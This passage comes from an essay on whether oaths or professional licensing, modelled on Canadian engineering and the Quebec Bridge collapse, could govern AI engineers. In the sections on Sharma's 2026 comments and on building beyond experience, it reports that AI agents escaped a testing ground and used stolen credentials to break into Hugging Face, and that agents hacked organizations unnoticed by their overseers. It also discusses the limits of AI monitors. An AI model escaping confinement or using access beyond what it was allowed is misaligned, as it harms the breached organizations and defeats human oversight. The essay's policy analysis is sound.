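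That defence is limited by the profession's knowledge. Customary care might well have protected Szlapka over the latticing at Quebec, because he used the usual method.

Sharma expects the threat of malpractice to help engineers resist their employers too. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean substandard care. Likewise, if the profession prohibited open-sourcing highly capable models, Meta could not order its engineers to do it. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, which would give managers a reason not to ask engineers to break the profession's rules. The licence would belong to the engineer, who could take it to a competitor or use it to reassure investors in a new firm.

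### Objections, and what Sharma added in 2026

Some people object that AI has no settled science on which to base standards. For this reason, Bryan Choi, a legal scholar who has written about treating software developers as professionals, doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers. Sharma replies that professionalizing would force the field to mature, and that doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work. But clinical trials can show that a drug works even when nobody can explain why, and AI engineers would need evidence of similar quality for their standards.

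Others object to licensing in general. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma accepts that some licences mainly protect insiders from competition, but answers that even the critics see a case for licensing where customers cannot judge the quality of the work.

She treats the medical profession as both a model and a warning. Medical boards have too little money to police doctors properly, and doctors who control the boards have used them to keep others out. Her remedies include a well-funded board, open proceedings and more lay members. She also suggests letting a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the standards. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with her main argument, which is that engineers should govern themselves, partly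 because government doesn't understand their work well enough.

The proposal has been mentioned in Congress but has gone no further. Fordham University's *Fordham professor Chinmayi Sharma imagines a Hippocratic oath for AI* reports that David Evan Harris, a policy adviser, brought it up at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models, not to individual engineers.

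Sharma returned to the subject in October 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI hacked into the technology company Hugging Face. In an interview for *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers* (Gosier, 2026), she admitted she had not expected "rogue AI" so soon. She argued that a profession would let engineers dissent from an order without resigning, because they could say it broke their professional standards. A professional association would set those standards, investigate breaches and protect its members.

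She also told Gosier that a law requiring licences would not be a quick fix. She said engineers first need ways to meet, share information and learn from each other across companies, because that is how professions develop. Canadian engineers had a society before they had licensing laws, which supports her view.

### How licensing fared in software

Licensing for software engineers has a discouraging record in the United States. Texas became the first state to license them in 1998, according to *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). Applicants could qualify through experience alone until 2006, when Texas began requiring them to take an exam in another branch of engineering because software had none. NSPE, the Texas board and two IEEE bodies developed a software exam. Ten licensing boards sent letters of support, according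 to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*.

NCEES, the national council that runs the licensing exams, first offered it in 2013. Only 81 candidates took it in the first five sittings. NSPE gives the number of first-time candidates in April 2017 for each of the exams that NCEES held once a year:

| Exam | First-time candidates |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 317 |
| Architectural | 90 |
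| Industrial and systems | 65 |
| Naval architecture and marine | 55 |
| Agricultural and biological | 37 |
| Software | 15 |

NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. In February 2018 it decided to drop the software engineering exam, which it held for the last time in April 2019. Tim Miller, its director of exam services, told NSPE that few software graduates were taking even the earlier fundamentals exam. He added that it is hard to attract candidates if the state boards aren't regulating the work.

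The second reason matters more for AI. Developers could do the same job without the licence, so they had little reason to sit the exam. Sharma's licence would be compulsory, which would solve the low turnout. But a regulator would have to be able to enforce it against unwilling companies, and Alberta's regulator recently lost a smaller dispute of this kind.

Canadian law protects the title "engineer" as well as the practice of engineering. APEGA, the Alberta regulator, objected when technology companies called unlicensed developers "software engineers". Some companies then changed their job titles in the province, and APEGA's *Engineering is a regulated profession for a reason* (2022) lists Google's DeepMind among them. APEGA took others to court, including Getty Images and the software company Jobber.

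APEGA then suffered two defeats in a week. On November 6, 2023, the Alberta government announced that it would exempt the title "software engineer" from licensing requirements. In *Notification of Changes to the Engineering and Geoscience Professions Act*, Nagendran, who headed APEGA, blamed lobbying by technology companies, which said they needed the title to recruit. Nagendran also wrote that APEGA had suggested adding "non-registered" to the title for people without a licence, but the government declined. On November 9 a judge dismissed the court application, as APEGA (2023) announced the next day. The judge found that the employees were not practising engineering, according to Mondaq's *Software engineer an industry norm or a professional designation*.

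The exemption took effect on December 7, and APEGA appealed the next day. It wanted a ruling on other titles, such as "data engineer", but the Court of Appeal held that the new law had ended the real dispute (Mondaq, *Eye On Regulation*, 2024). APEGA (2024) was partly reassured by the decision, because the court said that parts of the original ruling set no precedent, and "software engineer" remained the only exempt title. The province is now replacing the statute, and APEGA expects to come under the new Professional Governance Act in early 2027.

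The exemption covered only the title, and Nagendran stressed that anyone practising engineering in the technology industry still needed a licence. APEGA's *Regulating Licensed Software Engineers to Protect Public Safety* gives a two-part test: the work must concern the public interest and require engineering principles. Software for a self-driving car would probably meet both parts, while a general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify. Ontario's regulator says that only engineers and people working under them may develop safety-critical software. Some people who build AI in Canada may therefore already need a licence.

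APEGA concedes that software has no safety codes comparable to those for power engineers, who operate boilers and similar equipment. Without such codes, a regulator can check a developer's qualifications but has much less to check the software against.

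## Whether the engineers' model would work for AI

The case for giving AI engineers an oath or a licence like the Canadian engineers' seems to need four premises:

1. AI developers, like the designers of the Quebec Bridge, build beyond what experience has proven.
2. The people who do the building can see danger and stop it.
3. A promise or a code changes how they behave.
4. The field agrees on a standard of good work to hold them to.

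An oath works only if making a promise changes how people act. Licensing depends less on promises, because a regulator can bar an engineer who breaks the rules from practising, but the rules have to be worth enforcing.

### Building beyond experience

AI developers work beyond proven experience, but one objection to the comparison is that they can test their work far more easily than bridge builders. A developer can run a model through thousands of trials before releasing it, whereas nobody could load the Quebec Bridge until it broke and then build another.

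However, trials only help if they resemble real use, and AI trials can themselves do harm. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground. The agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and get information for a task, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

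A harder question is what developers can do about their own ignorance. The Royal Commission thought that engineers in 1908 could build a safe bridge of the same span if they used considerably more steel. Engineers can calculate the margin that extra steel gives. Doubling the cross-section of a bar in tension halves the unit stress for a given load, even if the engineer is unsure how large the load will be.

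AI developers can add safeguards, but they can't calculate how much safety each one adds. For example, they can run a monitor, a program that watches an AI system for signs of misbehaviour, but they have no equivalent of the unit stress for measuring the risk that remains. A second monitor may not help much if it misses the same things as the first.

Developers can also add a cruder safety margin by building a less capable system or giving it less access. This is more like keeping the bridge's span at 1,600 feet than adding steel. It probably works better than any monitor, although the July escape shows that developers can be wrong about how well they have confined a system.

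So the premise holds, but it helps the case for an oath less than one might expect. A conscientious bridge engineer who doubted the column formulas could add metal and carry on, but an AI engineer with similar doubts may have to wait or refuse, which employers are much less likely to accept.

### Seeing the danger and stopping it

The Royal Commission blamed the collapse on errors of judgment by Szlapka and Cooper. It ruled out a lack of common professional knowledge, neglect of duty and a desire to economize as causes. If that is right, the remedy is better judgment in the people at the top, so it makes sense to focus on the individual engineer.

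The historian Eda Kranakis (2004) argues in *Fixing the Blame* that the commission's own testimony and appendices contradict its verdict. She traces the weak chords, the underestimated weight and the high stress limits to how the project was organized. In her view, the weight error was a direct consequence of how the contracting company worked, not an accidental oversight by two men.

The appendices give her a good deal of support. The bridge company achieved almost nothing between 1887 and 1898. In 1900 leading American bankers examined its securities and declined to invest, and the company offered contractors part of their payment in its own bonds, at 60 percent of face value. This shortage of money led to the loss of three years of design work. In the rush that followed, the weight error went uncorrected. The government also told Phoenix that it wanted the bridge ready for Quebec's 300th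 anniversary in 1908.

But lack of money does not fully explain the collapse. The bridge company paid Phoenix by the pound, so Phoenix had no incentive to make the bridge too light. The commission also concluded that the haste did not cause the errors that brought the bridge down, because the designers had already made them.

The supervision arrangements are stronger evidence for Kranakis's argument. Cooper was nearly seventy and rarely well enough to leave New York. He paid his assistants out of a salary that the commission thought too small for his services alone, and he did so much detailed work himself that he had no time to question the data and theories behind the design. The company's directors appointed Hoare as chief engineer, who was supposed to direct the whole project, although they believed he was not competent to control it.

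The government had a chance to correct this in July 1903, when Collingwood Schreiber, the deputy minister of Railways and Canals, wanted to hire an independent bridge engineer. Cooper refused to accept one. Deans also resisted, urging Hoare to stop the plan immediately and telling Cooper that the government's approval was supposed to be "a mere formality".

The order that replaced the plan in August still required Schreiber's approval before anyone used a drawing. But his department treated Cooper's signature as enough, and a Phoenix engineer later testified that he had not considered the government's approval a condition for making the steel. Everyone involved therefore let the required outside check lapse.

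The commission wrote that an entirely novel problem always calls for the advice of several engineers, but it also found that the complete confidence everyone placed in Cooper "was deserved". These statements are hard to reconcile, and the second suggests how much the profession then trusted reputation. Cooper would have passed any licensing examination and could have sworn Kipling's Obligation sincerely.

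Kranakis has the better explanation of why nobody caught the errors. That does not excuse Cooper, who refused a reviewer and, as the commission pointed out, could have demanded more staff. Compulsory independent review would have dealt with both problems, because neither an eminent engineer nor a hurried company could have waived it.

AI engineers may find the danger harder to see. Kinloch could see the bend in A9-L, and McLure could measure it. But Gosier notes that AI agents have hacked into organizations without their human overseers knowing at the time.

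Engineers who do see a danger may also lack the power to act on it, and three dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 have raised this worry. The company fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". Chan reports both accounts:

- OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not give details.
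- Korbak said he was told that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

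The public evidence does not show who is right. An oath would probably have changed little, since nothing suggests that the three lacked conviction, and an oath does not protect employees from their employer.

A licence might have changed more. A professional body of the kind Sharma proposes could have set rules in advance for what an engineer may tell an outside evaluator. It could also have heard the dispute, which would have made both OpenAI and the researchers show their evidence to a third party. But it might have sided with OpenAI, because professions also have duties of confidentiality. A ruling for the researchers would have protected only their right to practise, and they would still have needed employment law to get their jobs back.

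### Whether promises and codes change conduct

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested a code of ethics on the people it is meant for. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half that the company valued strong ethical standards. They told the others that its culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. All the participants then chose between two actions, or "unsure", in each of 11 situations.

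The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the situations. In one, the developer could take data home on a personal drive or stay late at the office. Among professionals, 41 of the 49 who saw the code and 47 of the 56 who did not see it chose to stay, which is 84 percent of each group.

Another situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during the tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

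McNamara and colleagues acknowledge two important limits of their study. It measured what people said they would do, and the sample was small. With about 50 professionals in each group, the researchers would usually have missed an improvement of ten percentage points. The result rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

A much larger experiment did find modest effects, though it tested oaths rather than a code. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2025), Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues had 21,506 people in the United States and Britain play an online tax game. Players earned money by sorting, reported their income and paid 35 percent of the reported amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. They could lie without penalty. Some took no oath, and the rest took one of 21 versions.

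Ten of the oaths raised the share of income that players declared by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The best one cut the proportion of dishonest players from 31.3 to 18.5 percent, according to Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*. It named the act, promising honesty "when reporting my final income from the sorting task". An oath that called misreporting forbidden came second. Appeals to people's character or to their bonds with others had no significant effect.

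Other experiments also give mixed results. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, the share of dishonest messages in a game fell from 56 to 41 percent when future managers could sign an oath to tell the truth. The oath reduced lies that hurt the other player much more than lies that benefited both players. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a smaller effect across several studies, and in one of them the oath made people less honest.

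If these findings carry over to AI, most of the proposed oaths have the wrong form. Suskind's promise to treat every dataset with dignity is very general. A statement such as "I have run every test in the release plan and reported each failure", signed just before release, would be much closer to the wording that worked. IESE's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025), from the business school of one of the researchers, recommends oaths particularly where employees report information that is hard to verify. Safety test results are often hard to verify. Still, players in a tax game make one private decision within minutes of taking the oath, while an engineer may face years of pressure from managers and colleagues.

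The Dutch bankers' oath is a better guide to how oaths work in the workplace. Since 2015 the law has required every bank employee in the Netherlands to swear or promise, among other things, to put the customer's interests at the centre. An employee who breaks the oath can face disciplinary proceedings. Even so, two thirds of those who had sworn the oath did not feel bound by it, according to research reported in DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016).

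Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, tested bankers' behavior by sending trained auditors to 201 branches of two large banks. The auditors posed as customers who wanted an €8,000 car and had €12,000 in savings with no plans for the money. A Dutch household finance institute recommended that someone in this position keep €3,800 for emergencies, which left €8,200, enough to buy the car. A loan would only have cost the customer interest and fees.

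Nevertheless, 46.3 percent of the advisers favoured the loan. When the auditor began by asking what the bankers' oath was for, the figure fell to 29.9 percent. Asking how the bank protected its customers, without mentioning the oath, did not have this effect. Every adviser was legally required to have taken the oath, so the experiment measured the effect of being reminded of it, not of taking it. Some advisers may also have been more careful with a customer who seemed well informed. But the study shows that many people who have sworn to put customers first will not do so unless someone reminds them of the oath.

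This somewhat supports the idea behind the Iron Ring, which is meant to remind engineers of their promise as they work. Leonard Shara, then chief warden of the Corporation of the Seven Wardens, said in Times Higher Education's *Keeping engineers honest* (2016) that the ritual and ring "certainly do still have an impact" on conduct. Ron Gilkie, a former camp warden, said many senior engineers told him they reach for their rings when they face a difficult decision.

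These are sincere reports from men who ran the ceremony, but neither offers a measurement. A fair test would be difficult because Gilkie thinks most if not all Canadian engineers wear the ring, which leaves few to compare them with. The Dutch result doesn't settle the matter either, because a customer's question comes as a surprise at the moment of decision, whereas engineers may stop noticing a ring they have worn for thirty years.

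The story of the bridge may do more good than the promise. In the ACM experiment, none of the 19 students who recognized the Volkswagen case would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that knowing the story changed their answers. But the result is stronger than anything McNamara and colleagues found for the code of ethics, and is a reason to teach AI engineers about real failures in detail.

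### An agreed standard of good work

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, gave the best-known argument against copying medicine in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). By then at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, many of which resembled the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that such principles work in medicine because of things that AI development lacks:

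- **Common aims and a duty to a particular person.** Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health. AI developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of users.
- **A professional history.** Doctors have long-established norms of good conduct to draw on.
- **Proven methods.** Medicine has ways to turn a principle into a decision about a case. AI developers agree that systems should be fair, but not on what fairness requires of a particular one.
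- **Accountability.** Doctors who fail their patients can face malpractice suits and lose their licences.

Engineering is a partial counterexample. A bridge engineer also works for a company and has no patient, yet engineers have built a profession around a duty to the public. Legislation can create accountability, as the Dutch law did for bankers and as Sharma's proposed licence would for AI engineers. Mittelstadt himself suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI, and urged people to examine the ethics of organizations as well as individuals.

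The lack of proven methods is the most serious of the four gaps, because legislators cannot close it by passing a law. Quebec shows what can happen when a standard exists but does not fit the work. Hoare took most of the bridge's original specifications from the government's 1896 general rules for steel and iron bridges, which nobody had written for a bridge of this size. Cooper then amended the specifications, and the Royal Commission wrote that from August 1903 his instructions "from time to time were the specifications".

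AI companies are in a similar position when they write the standards for their own work. Gosier mentions a recent accord with the White House in which the heads of AI companies promised to police themselves. A licensing board could at least write the standards instead of the companies, but it would still have to find out which practices make a system safe.

The familiar engineering rule of "responsible charge" becomes hard to apply when an AI does much of the work. American engineers must have had responsible charge of any design they seal. NSPE's definition requires them to be actively engaged from conception to completion, and to make the engineering decisions themselves or supervise the people who do. An engineer who only reviews finished documents does not qualify.

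Suppose an AI writes most of a company's code, and each engineer submits 40 times as much per day as before. An engineer who spent eight hours a day only reading that code would have 12 minutes to read what used to be a full day's output. Under NSPE's definition, someone who approves such code after a quick look is not in responsible charge of it.

Structural engineers already rely on software whose code they have never read, but they can check its answers against a rough hand calculation. A large program seldom has a single answer that anyone can check this way.

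A more promising reply is that the engineer should instead decide what the program must do, what it may access, and which tests it has to pass. This could satisfy NSPE's rule if the engineer made those decisions before the AI started writing. Letting the same model write both the code and the tests would not be enough, because both could contain the same misunderstanding and it could go unnoticed. Close reading can miss such errors too. The commission called Cooper's examination of the Quebec plans "most thorough and painstaking", but the worst errors were in the assumptions behind the plans.
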